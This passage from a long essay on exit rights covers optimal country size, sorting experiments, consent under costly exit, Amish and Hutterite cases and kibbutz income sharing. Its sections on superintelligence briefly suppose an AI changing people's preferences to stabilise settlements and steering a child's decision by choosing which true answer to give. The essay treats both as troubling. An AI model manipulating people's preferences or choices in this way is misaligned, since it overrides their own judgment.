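as small as possible. Extra countries reduce the first term and increase the second, and the total is smallest where the two are equal. That gives *N*² = *ga*/(4*k*), or

*N* = ½√(*ga*/*k*).

If *ga*/*k* is 400, the efficient number is 10, and distance and taxes each cost the average person 10*k*. If the fixed cost of government then falls by 99%, *ga*/*k* rises to 40,000 and the efficient number rises to 100.

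When people vote on borders, Alesina and Spolaore find a larger number of countries, √(*ga*/2*k*), which is about 14 in the first case and 141 in the second. The smallest possible case, a single country voting on whether to split in half, shows why. In this example *ga* is 6*k*, and the split would double everyone's tax from *k* to 2*k*. People in the outer quarters of the line, who are half the population, would each have a government a quarter of the line closer, which is worth 1.5*k* to them. They and some people just inside them would gain overall, so about 58% vote for the split. But people near the old capital would pay more for a government farther away. The average distance falls by only an eighth of the line, worth 0.75*k*, while everyone pays an extra *k*, so the split leaves the average person worse off.

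This inefficiency is modest, since the average person's combined burden of distance and taxes is about 6% higher with fourteen countries than with ten. It could also in principle be removed, because people near the capital lose more from a split than people at the edges gain, and so could pay those at the edges to stay. The abstract of the working-paper version of *On the Number and Size of Nations* accordingly limits the finding of too many countries to a world "without an appropriate redistributive scheme".

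For the regress, the formula for the efficient number matters more than the vote, because it gives a size at which to stop dividing without anybody deciding which groups are peoples. Unlike a capacity test, which measures whether a group can do a state's job at all, the model measures whether a smaller state would be worth its cost. The efficient country shrinks towards a single person as *k* approaches zero. Mises thought that only technical considerations kept self-determination from reaching the individual, and *k* represents those considerations in the model.

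People in the model would accept being countries of one because they have no friends to lose and want nothing from their neighbours except a share of the tax bill. They also never move, so when they are dissatisfied the border has to move, which makes this a model of secession rather than exit. Because people with the same wishes always live side by side, the model cannot represent scattered minorities. Radax also objects that real borders rarely shift by small steps, because changing them at all is very expensive.

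Radax also tests the assumption that people live evenly along the line. With most other patterns of settlement, voters no longer reliably create too many countries, and they often create too few. In one example, most people live near one end of the line, and voters settle on two countries when three would be efficient. People just outside the crowded country want to join it because its government is closer and many taxpayers share the cost. Each person who joins lowers the tax further, which attracts more people. Alesina and Spolaore's formula for the number of countries voters choose is therefore a poor guide to how many communities free people would form, although the trade-off behind it is much more robust.

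*Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) adds commerce to the trade-off by modelling borders as a barrier to it. As transport becomes cheaper, countries at first grow to bring more trade inside their borders. Later they form international unions that keep trade open across borders, which allows countries to shrink again. If an authority like Alexander's UniGov kept the peace and kept markets open, it would probably push in the same direction as a fall in *k*, since a community would no longer need to be large to be safe or prosperous.

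### Moving between communities, in theory and in the laboratory

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described the opposite case, in which people move between American towns with fixed borders. Residents have a reason to understate how much they value a park if their answer affects their taxes, so a town council can't find out by asking them. Tiebout argued that they reveal it by where they choose to live. According to *Local Residential Sorting and Public Goods Provision*, this requires enough communities to suit every kind of taste, and each must charge every resident an equal share of what its services cost. People then sort themselves into the towns that suit them, and competition between towns keeps costs down.

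If that worked, universal exit would produce a stable and good settlement. The evidence from American towns is mixed. Robbett's review reports that people seldom cite public services as their reason for moving, but that schools and taxes influence where they go once they have decided to move for another reason. Direct tests have given conflicting results, partly because nobody can observe how much a family values a park.

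In a laboratory experiment reported in *Local Institutions and the Dynamics of Community Sorting*, Robbett (2014) assigned values to students in groups of eight, in 17 sessions of 20 rounds. Four students in each group earned a lot from public spending in their community and four earned little. In every round each student chose one of six locations, paid towards spending there and saw how all six had done. Moving cost a small fee. In some sessions students contributed whatever they liked. In others each location had a fixed tax or a fixed level of spending, with residents sharing the bill equally. In the rest, residents voted on the tax.

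When contributions were voluntary, people never settled down. The whole group would have earned most by staying together, but did so in only half the rounds. The students who placed the highest value on spending were usually the first to leave, apparently because they disliked living with people who contributed less than they did. The movement left the group earning less than theory predicts for people who contribute selfishly and can't move.

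Equal taxes stopped most of the movement. Over the last five rounds, students in these sessions lived with others of their own type 94% of the time. But with fixed policies, they often settled in the wrong place. The four who valued spending highly would have done best in an available location with a tax of 85. Yet once all four were together, none of them could gain by moving alone if the tax there was between about 9 and 315. So they stayed where they had first gathered, and the fixed-policy sessions achieved only about half the possible gain from sorting. Where residents could vote, they took about six rounds to sort, compared with two and a half under fixed taxes, but then chose almost exactly the right tax and achieved nearly all of the gain.

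Robbett's 2011 dissertation includes a further experiment in which the best outcome required compromise. Eight students had preferred policies of 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85, with two students preferring each. Students earned one point for every member of their group, including themselves, and lost more points the further the group's policy was from their preferred one. Two students with the same preference could form a group with their ideal policy and earn 2 points each. If they joined the nearest pair and chose a policy halfway between their preferences, all four would earn 3.4 points each.

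In seven sessions with fixed policies, no group of eight reached this outcome, and nearly all split into four pairs. Ten times, someone moved alone to a location with a compromise policy and waited for others to follow, for a little over two rounds on average, but this never succeeded. In eight sessions with voting, most students ended up in the larger mixed groups. Some of these groups were what remained of the original eight. Others formed after a pair had split off. One student joined the neighbouring pair, a partner with the same preference followed, and their two votes shifted the policy towards the middle. Students tried this seven times, and it worked six times.

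The participants were students playing for small sums, with no homes or languages to lose, so the percentages don't carry over to real communities. The comparison still matters for the archipelago because it held other things equal. The same arrangements were stable with or without voting, and people who could only leave ended up in worse ones. All three designs allow a world of landlords and kings whose subjects can leave. Such a world might sort people very thoroughly and still keep them stuck under policies that none of them would have chosen.

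Robbett cites one contrary result, from a 1997 computer model by Ken Kollman, John Miller and Scott Page. The voting system that served people worst in a single town served them best once they could move between several, because it made minorities so dissatisfied that they left to find towns of their own. The model compared voting systems, so it doesn't show that people could do without a vote.

The first experiment in the dissertation resembles the story of A and B, and Robbett returned to its subject in *Community dynamics in the lab* (2016). Contributions were voluntary, and a community's public spending was worth less to each resident as more people arrived. Students who valued public spending highly moved to empty locations and paid generously. The others followed as soon as the new place was better than their own, contributions fell, and the founders left again. Charging for entry mostly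 attracted people who valued public spending highly, but some of them still let others pay.

Other experimenters let members decide whom to admit, the right that brought B peace, and this raised contributions. But in one experiment Robbett describes, the most cooperative groups turned away so many people that they earned less, although each extra member would have benefited them.

### What a superintelligence could change

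Several of these obstacles are coordination failures, which a superintelligence could easily remove. The four students stuck at the wrong tax only needed someone to tell them all to move to the right location in the same round. The lone founders of compromise groups needed three others to come with them. An AI that knew what everyone wanted could propose such moves, guarantee that nobody would arrive alone, and find near equivalents for people who wanted a certain kind of neighbour. It could also lower the fixed cost of government and work out what the people near a capital should pay the people at the edges.

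A superintelligence could also help find a stable arrangement. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) cites Ballester's proof that deciding whether one exists, under core, Nash or individual stability, is NP-complete in general. A proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast in every case. A superintelligence might still handle the cases that arise in practice well enough.

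But more computing power can't find a stable arrangement where none exists. A person can check all five arrangements of the three households in a minute, and every one fails because of what the households want and because each can live in only one place at a time. A and B have the same problem. An AI could make sure that B always had an empty house to go to, but it couldn't give A the company of someone who wants to be alone.

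Cheaper movement could even make settlements less stable. If moving cost a household 1.5, household 2 would not leave household 1 for a gain of 1, and the first pair to form would last unless somebody paid household 2 to go. UniGov's free flights would remove the cost that kept the pair together. Similar costs may keep some real communities stable, so a world of effortless exit might be much less stable than the present one. That would be a poor reason to keep leaving expensive, since the same costs hold people in places they hate.

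An AI could also stop the households from moving by changing their preferences. If household 2 came to prefer household 1 to household 3, the community 12 would be stable. Nozick ruled out the equivalent in his thought experiment by forbidding people to imagine companions designed to want to stay. It is hard to see how a settlement reached by changing people's preferences would respect anyone's choice of community.

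The households could instead bind themselves to take turns, so that each spent a third of its time with its favourite, a third with its second choice and a third alone. By the values used earlier, this is worth about 1.7 to each household, far more than being left out for good. But the pair living together could always do better by staying put and excluding the third household, which would give them 3 and 2. The agreement would last only if somebody enforced it, and the enforcer would sometimes have to make a household leave a home it wanted to keep, or stop it from joining a willing neighbour.

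## What makes a right to leave real, and who lacks it

The students in Robbett's experiments could compare every location and move easily, but a woman raised in a closed religious community may be able to do neither. This affects the community's authority as well as its stability, because people often defend harsh communities by saying that members who stay when they could leave have consented to the rules.

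The argument is at least as old as Plato's *Crito*, which Leslie Green cites in *Rights of Exit*. Socrates, awaiting execution, refuses to escape from prison. He reasons that any adult Athenian who dislikes the laws may take his property and go elsewhere, so one who stays has agreed to obey them. The British political philosopher Brian Barry made a more cautious claim, quoted in Phillips's *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), that staying in an association one has the power to leave "establishes a presumption" that one prefers it to the best alternative.

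Either version assumes that the member knows alternatives exist, can form a preference for one of them, can bear the burdens of leaving, and has somewhere to go. Formal exit means only that no one forces the member to stay, which guarantees none of these conditions. Effective exit also requires the knowledge, means and destination needed to leave. Philosophers disagree about whether it also requires that the member be able to want to leave.

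According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American political theorist William Galston set several conditions for a meaningful right of exit. Members must know that there are other ways to live, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and able to act on their assessment, and be fit to take part in another way of life. Fitness depends largely on what a person learned as a child, so Galston's conditions concern how a community schools its children as well as whether it lets members leave.

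### Knowing about alternatives and wanting one

Kukathas may be right that nobody is coercing Fatima. But if she has never heard of another way to live, we can't tell from her staying what she thinks of her own. Meliha would stay too, even though she finds her community's way of life outrageous.

Whether someone is able to want an alternative is harder to judge. In a 2002 article on women's rights of exit, the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the groups that treat women worst also tend to give girls less schooling, marry them off young and teach them that their worth lies in serving a family. A girl brought up this way has little ability to use her formal right to leave, while the elders who govern her have the same right but little reason to use it. Phillips quotes Okin as saying that such women may not see leaving as "a desirable or even an imaginable option".

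Phillips accepts that oppression can narrow what people imagine, but doubts that this explains forced marriage in Britain. Young people there know whether they want to marry a particular person, and she finds no evidence that they fail to notice the pressure. Refusing is hard because they may lose their family and, as many see it, their religion and culture too.

Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain someone's choices. It may forbid an option, attach a penalty such as banishment to it, or shape people so that choosing it would mean becoming a different person. He illustrates the last with Sawitri Saharso's research on abused Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. These women have the same right to divorce under Dutch law as anyone else, but they have generally learned that a wife owes her husband unconditional obedience and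 that a woman gains adult standing through marriage. Their parents would also often be ashamed to take them back. Fagan argues that such a woman would therefore lose far more by divorcing than a secular neighbour would.

Fagan quotes a Hindu woman who compared her culture to blood running through every vein in her body. She also called the honour she had to uphold "false", so she could still judge her culture. Fagan concedes that many people question their upbringing and leave successfully. Okin's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about degree: the upbringing that gives some women the most reason to leave also makes leaving harder for them, but not unthinkable.

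The American legal scholar Martha Mahoney, whose work Phillips discusses, warned against treating exit as the test of whether a woman can act for herself. If a woman stays with a violent man, outsiders tend to conclude either that the violence can't have been serious or that she has no will of her own. A woman can have good reasons to stay without agreeing to be hit. Many women who stay describe themselves as capable people who are protecting their children and expect the man to change, and a significant number of men do stop being violent.

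### What leaving costs

The Peace of Augsburg, in 1555, let German princes choose the religion of their territories and let subjects who disagreed emigrate. Barry recalls it in an essay reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003). Subjects first had to pay their debts to the prince, which could make leaving impossible, so the poorest had formal but not effective exit.

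Socrates' Athenians could take their property with them if they left, but members of the modern Hutterite colonies of western Canada hold no private property and leave with nothing. When expelled members sued for a share of their colony's assets, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) on the ground of the colony's religious autonomy. According to Phillips, most theorists think leavers should get something. Jeff Spinner-Halev, an American political theorist, suggested that colonies keep an exit fund and pay each leaver a few thousand dollars. Even Kukathas accepts that leavers have some claim, though he doesn't see how to put a figure on it.

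Barry divided the costs of exit into three kinds, according to what a liberal state may do about them. Suppose the farmer leaves the valley and its faith and moves to the city.

- She can no longer take part in the temple's rites. This is an intrinsic cost, which comes with the loss of membership itself. The state can't remove it without telling the temple whom to admit.
- Her mother stops answering her letters. This is an associative cost, which comes from other people's freedom to choose their company. No liberal state could force the mother to write.
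- She finds work with a firm owned by believers, which dismisses her for having left the faith. This is an external cost, and the state may forbid it unless the job really requires a believer. If her former community organises a boycott that ruins her business, the state may make it pay compensation.

In the essay that Matravers and Pike reprinted, Barry says that people who leave or are expelled must not suffer "gratuitous losses". Distinguishing these from other losses is a sensible guide to what a community may be blamed for, but Phillips objects that it doesn't measure how hard it is to leave. A devout Catholic might mind excommunication far more than losing a job, yet Barry's state can remedy only the lost job. Barry counts a cost as excessive when it is unfair, but even a fair cost may keep someone from leaving.

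Leaving a culture always involves some loss. Phillips quotes the political theorist Jacob Levy's remark that "everything about a culture is an exit barrier", including the language, the jokes and the relatives. A culture that people could leave without losing anything would not have given them much. Effective exit therefore has to mean being able to leave without unbearable loss, and people will disagree about what is bearable.

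Kukathas holds that people are just as free to leave however much they would lose by leaving. To defend this, he imagines being a chief executive who wants to become a professor, and someone offers him a billion dollars to stay. Leaving has become enormously expensive, but it would be odd to say that he is no longer free to go.

The example is persuasive partly because the billion dollars is a gift that makes staying better. Baccarini and Perhat answer with a second version of Meliha, whose community has instead made every alternative to staying miserable. She knows about other communities and wants to join one, but she would probably die on the journey. If she survived, she would lack the skills to live decently because her community had kept her from acquiring them.

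Phillips adds that turning down money is different from ceasing to be the person one thinks one is. She points out that British judges have come to treat freedom as a matter of degree, at least when deciding whether someone married freely. In 1971 an English court upheld the marriage of a seventeen-year-old Sikh girl because nobody had threatened her life, limb or liberty. By 1983 the Court of Appeal was asking whether pressure of any kind had overborne a young woman's mind. Ten years later a Scottish judge annulled the marriage of a financially independent man of thirty whose family had led him to believe that his refusal to marry had killed his father.

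A simple calculation shows why cost matters to consent even if Kukathas is right about freedom. Let *b* be what a member gains from belonging to the community, *h* the harm its rules do to her, *o* the value of a settled life outside, and *c* the cost of getting there. She will stay as long as

*b* − *h* ≥ *o* − *c*,

which means as long as *h* is no greater than *b* − *o* + *c*. Each extra unit of cost therefore lets the community do her one more unit of harm without losing her. If *b* is 10, *o* is 6 and *c* is 1, she will put up with harm of 5. If the community raises *c* to 8, she will put up with 12, which is more than everything she gains by belonging. If staying proved consent, a community could obtain her consent to worse treatment simply by making it more expensive to leave. Kukathas can still call her free, but he can't then use her staying as evidence that she accepts the rules.

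### Somewhere to go

Kukathas does require that dissenters have somewhere to go. Phillips observes that this condition is also a matter of degree, and borrows an example from Karl Marx. A wage labourer may leave any particular employer, but he can't leave employers as a class as long as he has to work for one. Someone who objects to what all the available communities have in common is in the same position.

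People who leave also need somewhere they can bear to live. Phillips describes the work of Britain's Forced Marriage Unit, a government office that was handling about 350 cases a year when she wrote. It helped people escape their families and found them somewhere safe to stay, often in refuges set up for women with children. Some went back because they were lonely, and some of them asked the unit for help a second or third time when their families began pressing them to marry again. Women who had come from abroad to join a husband had even fewer options, because they could claim almost no public money until they had permission to remain permanently, and the husband had to apply for it.

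### Beyond exit

*Beyond exit rights* (Weinstock, 2005) describes what many philosophers think follows if all four premises hold. They hold that if nothing objectively prevents a member from leaving and she stays despite harsh treatment, the state should infer that membership is worth more to her, all things considered, than an end to that treatment, and should therefore leave the group alone. Weinstock wants to reframe the debate so that exit alone doesn't decide it.

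Even if the inference is correct, it may prove little, because the member has compared only life in the community, harsh treatment included, with life outside it. She may well prefer to stay and have the treatment stop, but exit never offers her that. The legal theorist Ayelet Shachar, whom Phillips quotes, calls this a "cruel choice of penalties". She argues that it puts the whole burden of resolving the conflict on the individual and relieves the group and the state of any duty to change things. Phillips also recalls the economist Albert Hirschman's contrast between exit and voice, meaning an attempt to change an organisation from inside. Relying too much on exit can weaken voice, because critics who have left are no longer there to criticise the group from inside.

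Green made a related argument about internal minorities, his term for minorities within a minority group, such as gay members of a small church. He argued that leaving a religion or culture is risky and wrenching, so being able to leave doesn't cancel a person's other rights. Kukathas answered that people may freely take on large risks. In *Rights of Exit*, Green agrees but says this misses the point, since almost everyone thinks citizens need other rights against their state even if they may emigrate. Kukathas therefore has to show that leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members need no other rights.

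He could show this easily for a chess club, but not for the farmer's valley, where the council also controls her court, her water and her children's school.

### Children

A young child can't meet any of the four premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it makes no sense to speak of a young child's freedom to leave the family, and that a guardian's authority usually serves the child's interests. But by the time these children grow up and decide whether to stay, other people have settled much of what they know, want and can do.

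The best-known legal case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are a Christian group who live mostly by farming and avoid much modern technology. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and one from a related church, were fined five dollars each for keeping their fourteen- and fifteen-year-old children out of school after the eighth grade. They believed high school would teach worldly values and endanger the children's salvation. The United States Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. It thought one or two more years of school would make little difference to children who were learning farm and household work at home.

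The state argued that a child who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life elsewhere. The court called this speculative because it saw no evidence that people who left became a burden on society, and it thought their practical skills and habits of hard work would serve them well. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the court had weighed the parents' freedom against the state's interest without asking the children. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified about her own views, and she agreed with her parents.

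Douglas also noted that many Amish children left, citing a scholar's finding that 30% had left one Pennsylvania church and reports of rates up to 50% elsewhere. Spinner-Halev later put the figure at around 20% and took it as evidence that leaving is possible despite the short schooling. Phillips reports Barry's complaint that Spinner-Halev treated the figure as high enough to show that people can leave but too low to raise concern about how poorly prepared they are.

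A departure rate can't establish whether the people who stay are free to leave. If 20 of 100 young people leave, the other 80 may all be content, or half of them may long to go but be afraid to. Kukathas points out that leavers are often poor and powerless, and that "Amish elders do not commonly defect." This shows that some vulnerable people manage to leave, but not that the rest could.

In strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, religious texts are the core of a boy's education. Spinner-Halev thought that these boys might be worse prepared than the Amish for life outside, since some know a great deal about Jewish texts and little else. A young man who can build a barn has a skill to offer employers elsewhere, but one who has studied only the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, may need years of schooling first, and he has to begin it just as he loses the people who used to support him.

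The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future". They can't yet choose how to live, so adults must bring them up with the knowledge and skills to choose later. An education designed to leave only one future possible violates that right, though no upbringing can keep every future open, since a child who spends her afternoons on the violin will never be a great gymnast. Barry took a similar view of parents' power, quoting John Stuart Mill's warning against treating another person's affairs as one's own.

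Kukathas accepts that his theory provides no such protection. Baccarini and Perhat quote him admitting that it leaves children "at the mercy of their groups", even where a group mutilates girls. He finds this troubling but is more afraid of a state with the authority to decide what is morally right for everyone.

### Two proposals for telling children about the outside

In the essay on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander concedes that free flights from UniGov's embassies won't help children who don't know they can leave, or who have learned that leaving would be evil or a betrayal of their family. He therefore requires every child in the archipelago to attend a class taught by a UniGov representative, whatever other education the child receives. The teacher describes the other communities, including the capital, presents what Alexander calls a basic "non-brainwashed" view of the world, and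 tells each child where to find the nearest representative and ask to leave. The children are also reminded that anyone with enough supporters can have a ship.

The class is a large exception to Alexander's rule that each community decides how much information it receives from the others. It is also hard to teach neutrally. Alexander describes the capital as an inoffensive option for people with no particular preference, but devout parents might consider it the most dangerous place on the list. UniGov also has to decide whether children must learn the age of the earth to have a non-brainwashed view of the world.

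Hope and Ludlow (2025) reach a similar position in *Farewell to Westphalia*. They advocate self-governing communities that organise online using blockchains, which are shared digital records, and they would let members give up many rights. A puritan community could ban music, for example. But they ask how people who have never heard music could understand what they were giving up. They conclude that nobody can forfeit access to knowledge of other communities, because losing it would undermine the right to exit. Even someone who chose to become a slave would keep a right to basic education and might have to leave a deposit large enough to pay for a new start.

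Hope and Ludlow would let a community describe the outside world as depraved, since no neutral authority could dictate a fair picture, but the community couldn't stop members from seeing that world for themselves. Hope and Ludlow point out that Hasidic Jews, Mormons and Mennonites have survived for generations among neighbours who live quite differently.

They are less definite about children. They ask whether a community may stop a seventeen-year-old from exploring other communities, and at what age such control should end if not at seventeen, but they let each community decide. This is in tension with their claim that the right to exit matters more than a community's integrity. A right to knowledge that begins at eighteen comes after the years in which parents and teachers do most to shape a person's wishes. It is also hard to see how parents could forfeit this knowledge for their child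 if nobody can forfeit it for themselves.

### The price in upbringing

A formal right to leave requires only that a community not stop its members from leaving. Each further requirement that makes the right more effective takes some decision about children away from parents and elders.

| What a future leaver needs | What the community can no longer decide alone |
|---|---|
| To know that other communities exist | What its children may hear about |
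| To be able to compare them | Whether children learn to read widely and question what they are taught |
| To be able to live in one | How long children stay at school, and in which language |
| To be able to want to go | What children learn to fear, and what they believe they owe their families |

Baccarini and Perhat think this trade-off is justified. They would leave people free to form illiberal communities, but would not let them object to policies that enable others to choose differently. That seems right for the first row, since a child loses nothing by hearing that other places exist. It is less obvious further down the table, because an Amish boy who spends those hours in a high school classroom isn't learning to farm beside his father. In the last row, outsiders would supervise what a mother may tell her daughter about God.

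Governments can also misuse the idea of an open future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes China barring people under eighteen from mosques in Xinjiang and keeping Uighur children from using their own language in class, and defending this partly as keeping their futures open. Unlike Alexander's class, which adds to what children know, these measures take away a way of life they might have chosen. Whether a policy adds knowledge or removes options is a useful test, but a state determined to assimilate a minority is unlikely to apply it honestly.

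### Whether a superintelligence could lower the price

Much of this burden is due to timing. Outsiders want to prepare children for another life before they leave because adults who leave unprepared find it so hard to catch up. A superintelligence could do most of this preparation after they leave. If a woman of twenty left the Amish with eight years of schooling, it could teach her whatever she needed for life in the city, at her own pace, and make sure she had a home and an income while she learned. The Amish could then take their children out of school at fourteen without making it much harder for them to leave as adults. Hutterites who left could start again with outside money, and the colonies could keep their common property.

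That would remove most of the third row of the table. It would do little for the first, because a person who has never heard of the city won't go there to be taught. Some news of the outside still has to reach her at home. An AI could intrude less than Alexander's class by answering children's questions privately and volunteering only that other communities exist and that help is available. Parents might well object to this more than to a weekly lesson, since the AI would know far more than they did and would always be there.

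They would also have reason to worry about the AI's influence. Hope and Ludlow's point that no picture of the outside world is neutral applies more strongly to a teacher that can predict how each answer will affect a student. If one true description of the city would lead a girl to leave and another would lead her to stay, the AI would in effect be choosing for her when it picked one. It could reduce this problem by letting her parents answer as well, or by letting her talk to people who had left and people who had come back.

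Barry's associative costs would remain. A superintelligence could find the farmer new friends in the city, but it could not get her mother to write to her without interfering with her mother's freedom.

### A mind shaped never to want to leave

Suppose a community could use training, drugs or engineering to ensure that its members never wanted to leave. Fagan quotes Kukathas's view that "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free." On this view, the members are free to leave because nobody would stop them if they tried. An authority that checked only whether people were being kept from leaving would find nothing wrong, and no member would ever complain to it.

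People can be free to leave even when their upbringing explains why they want to stay. Upbringing shapes everyone's wishes, including those of people who leave. Fatima's contentment with her village doesn't show that anyone has made her unable to leave it.

A better test is whether her wish to stay depends on how the village treats her. If her neighbours began to beat her children, she would presumably start to think about leaving. In the earlier calculation, some amount of harm *h* would make her leave. No amount of harm would drive out a mind shaped to stay whatever happens, so its right to exit does not limit what the community may do to it. A monk who has vowed to endure anything is a harder case, but he can usually reconsider the vow, even if he never does.

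Hope and Ludlow discuss someone who voluntarily takes a pill that makes them resistant to learning about other cultures. They worry that people could become prisoners of decisions their past selves made, and say that communities must provide the tools to undo such choices. But a person who has taken the pill won't want the tools. Using them on her anyway would override her present wishes, while leaving her alone would defer to wishes that the pill produced. An adult who took it knowingly at least made a choice that others might respect, but a child whose parents gave it to her did not choose it at all.

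Forbidding parents to do this would take one more decision about upbringing away from the community. It is probably the easiest of these restrictions to justify, because the others are of little use without it. A community allowed to determine what its children are able to want could teach Alexander's class, let anyone leave with a generous payment, and still never lose a member.

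## What a community loses when anyone may leave

Few communities can shape their members so thoroughly, so a right to leave usually costs them something. Critics of exit rights argue that it costs them self-rule itself:

1. A group governs itself only if its decisions bind members who voted against them.
2. If leaving costs nothing, a decision binds only the members who are willing to accept it.
3. So if leaving costs nothing, the group has nothing left to govern.

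Suppose the valley votes by 60 to 40 to double the tithe and build a flood wall. A second valley across the hill is identical except that it has no wall and no extra tithe, and moving there is free. The 40 who voted against the wall move there. The remaining 60 then pay for a wall they all wanted, which they could have funded through voluntary contributions.

### Rules that bind people who are free to go

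A dissenter usually has no otherwise identical valley nearby to move to, and she can't opt out of a single decision without leaving her own. If she thinks the wall is a waste of money but stays for her orchard and her neighbours, the council can make her pay for it even though she voted against it. The second premise wrongly equates accepting a community with accepting everything it decides.

In the earlier calculation, a member tolerates harm of up to *b* − *o* + *c*, where *b* is her gain from belonging, *o* is the value of life outside, and *c* is the burden of leaving. If leaving is no burden, *c* is zero, and the community can still impose harm of up to *b* − *o*. If *b* is 10 and *o* is 6, that limit is 4.

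Free exit therefore caps what a majority can impose on each member, and the cap falls to zero only where the member has somewhere just as good to go. Nozick's imagined worlds meet this condition, since a dissenter could imagine the same valley without the wall. A real archipelago would come closer to meeting it as the number of islands grew. A superintelligence that found every leaver a near equivalent of their old community would lower the cap further, and would lower it more as the matches improved.

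A community can make some decisions with very little power to enforce them. An orchestra whose players may all resign still decides what to play on Saturday, and the violinists who dislike the piece play it anyway because next month's programme may suit them better. The destruction argument is strongest for punishment and for rules under which the same people lose every year, such as redistribution. If a thief may leave the night before her trial, the community can punish her only if she chooses to stay.

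A community can fairly require people who leave to answer for what they have done and pay what they already owe. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on the right to leave that protect public order and other people's rights. Redistribution is harder to protect, because it relies on income that members haven't earned yet.

### Five members who share their income

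Suppose five people earn 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 a year and share the total equally. Each person leaves once they would do better alone, and they go one at a time, starting with the highest earner.

| Earnings of those still sharing | Equal share | Who would do better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | The members earning 10 and 8 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | The members earning 8 and 6 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 4 | The member earning 6 |
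| 4, 2 | 3 | The member earning 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Nobody |

These members leave even though nobody has changed their mind about equality. The member who earns 6 had no reason to leave at first, because sharing cost her nothing, but she leaves because two others did. The member who earns 4 at first gained 2 a year from sharing, but eventually leaves too.

Suppose the five also have something they enjoy only as members, such as a good school or a dining hall full of friends, worth 3.5 a year to each of them however many belong. While all five share, each has 6 plus 3.5, or 9.5. The top earner still leaves, because she can get 10. The other four then have 5 plus 3.5, or 8.5, which is more than any of them could earn alone, so they stay.

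She gains 0.5 by leaving, and each of the others loses 1. They could have kept her by letting her take 6.5 instead of 6. That would have left 23.5 for the other four, or nearly 5.9 each, which is more than the 5 they get without her. Free exit thus pushes the group towards paying people what they could earn elsewhere. The members can still decide how to share, and they can bind the member who earns 8, but a majority that wants all five to share equally can't have that unless the shared good is worth at least 4.

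### The kibbutzim

Jewish settlers founded the first kibbutz in Palestine in 1910, and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members shared their incomes equally, and any member could leave. In 1995 Israel had 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) analyses them as a form of insurance. People joined, or grew up there, before anyone knew how much they could earn. Equal sharing protected members who could earn only a little, but gave those who could earn a lot a reason to leave.

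In Abramitzky's model, half the members turn out to earn a high income *H* and half a low income *L*. Each has also put wealth *K* into the common fund, and leavers forfeit it. A high earner stays under equal sharing if

(*H* + *L*)/2 + *K* ≥ *H*,

which means if *K* is at least (*H* − *L*)/2. With incomes of 10 and 2, *K* has to be at least 4. If it is only 3, the best arrangement that keeps everyone gives high earners 10, the same as they could get outside, and low earners 8. Common wealth plays the part of the shared good in the example of the five, and a kibbutz with more of it can afford more equality.

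The rules of the kibbutzim fit this account. Members handed over whatever they owned or earned, and the by-laws forbade dividing the property among them even if the kibbutz dissolved. Much of the wealth was in swimming pools, tennis courts and gardens that only residents could enjoy. In Stanford Magazine, Abramitzky remarks that people who leave can take their brains with them, but not their houses or their share of the pool. Kibbutzim also screened applicants, because equal sharing attracts people who expect to earn little.

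Members who slacked faced the disapproval of people they ate with every day. One veteran of the first kibbutz remembered a man who left the morning after he felt this disapproval in the dining hall, though nobody had reproached him. In this case, the group benefited more than he did from his right to leave.

Abramitzky used census records that followed the same people from 1983 to 1995, when all kibbutzim still shared equally. More than 20% of members left in those years. Members with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave, while those in low-skilled jobs were over 9 points less likely. In the city, former members earned more than otherwise similar people who had always lived there. The able therefore tended to leave first, as in the example. But most members stayed for those twelve years in communities that took everything they earned, and by then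 kibbutzim had combined equal sharing with a right to leave for more than seventy years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that free exit leaves a group nothing to govern, although leaving a kibbutz was costly.

In 1985 the Israeli government introduced a drastic anti-inflation programme, which left many kibbutzim with crushing debts. How badly each one suffered depended largely on when it had borrowed. Richer kibbutzim had previously covered the debts of poorer ones, but new regulations ended this. Communities with similar living standards suddenly had very different amounts of wealth, mostly through luck, which made the financial crisis close to an experiment.

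Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and later gave up less of their equality. In Abramitzky's sample of 184, an increase of one standard deviation in wealth raised a kibbutz's chance of keeping full equal sharing from about 14% to 26%. Belonging to the more socialist of the two main movements also raised the chance, from about 14% to 23%, but Abramitzky found no link between a kibbutz's socialist vote and the rate at which people left. Wealth alone accounted for 14% of the variation in equality and ideology alone for 6%, so most of it had other causes.

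By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything. Most let members keep part of their earnings and pooled the rest. They made this change through their own procedures, so in one sense self-rule survived. But members who preferred the old arrangement lost it because their better-paid neighbours could leave. Whether that counts as a defeat for self-rule depends on whether one thinks those neighbours' earnings belonged to the kibbutz or were their own to give.

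### Leaving with nothing, or with a bill

In *Hofer v. Hofer*, a group of Hutterites sued unsuccessfully for a share of their colony's assets. They had not asked to leave the colony, which expelled them after they joined another church, the Radio Church of God. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsion.

Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that Canadian courts treat church property as a trust for people who belong to the church. Anyone outside the terms of the trust is free to leave but can claim nothing, however many years they have worked. A person leaving a Hutterite colony takes only their skills, unless the colony makes them a gift. The same view of ownership helped Hutterites in the Court of Appeal's *Reverend Joseph K. Wipf v. The Queen* (1975). They owed income tax on the subsistence their colonies allowed them, but not on an equal share of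 the colonies' profits.

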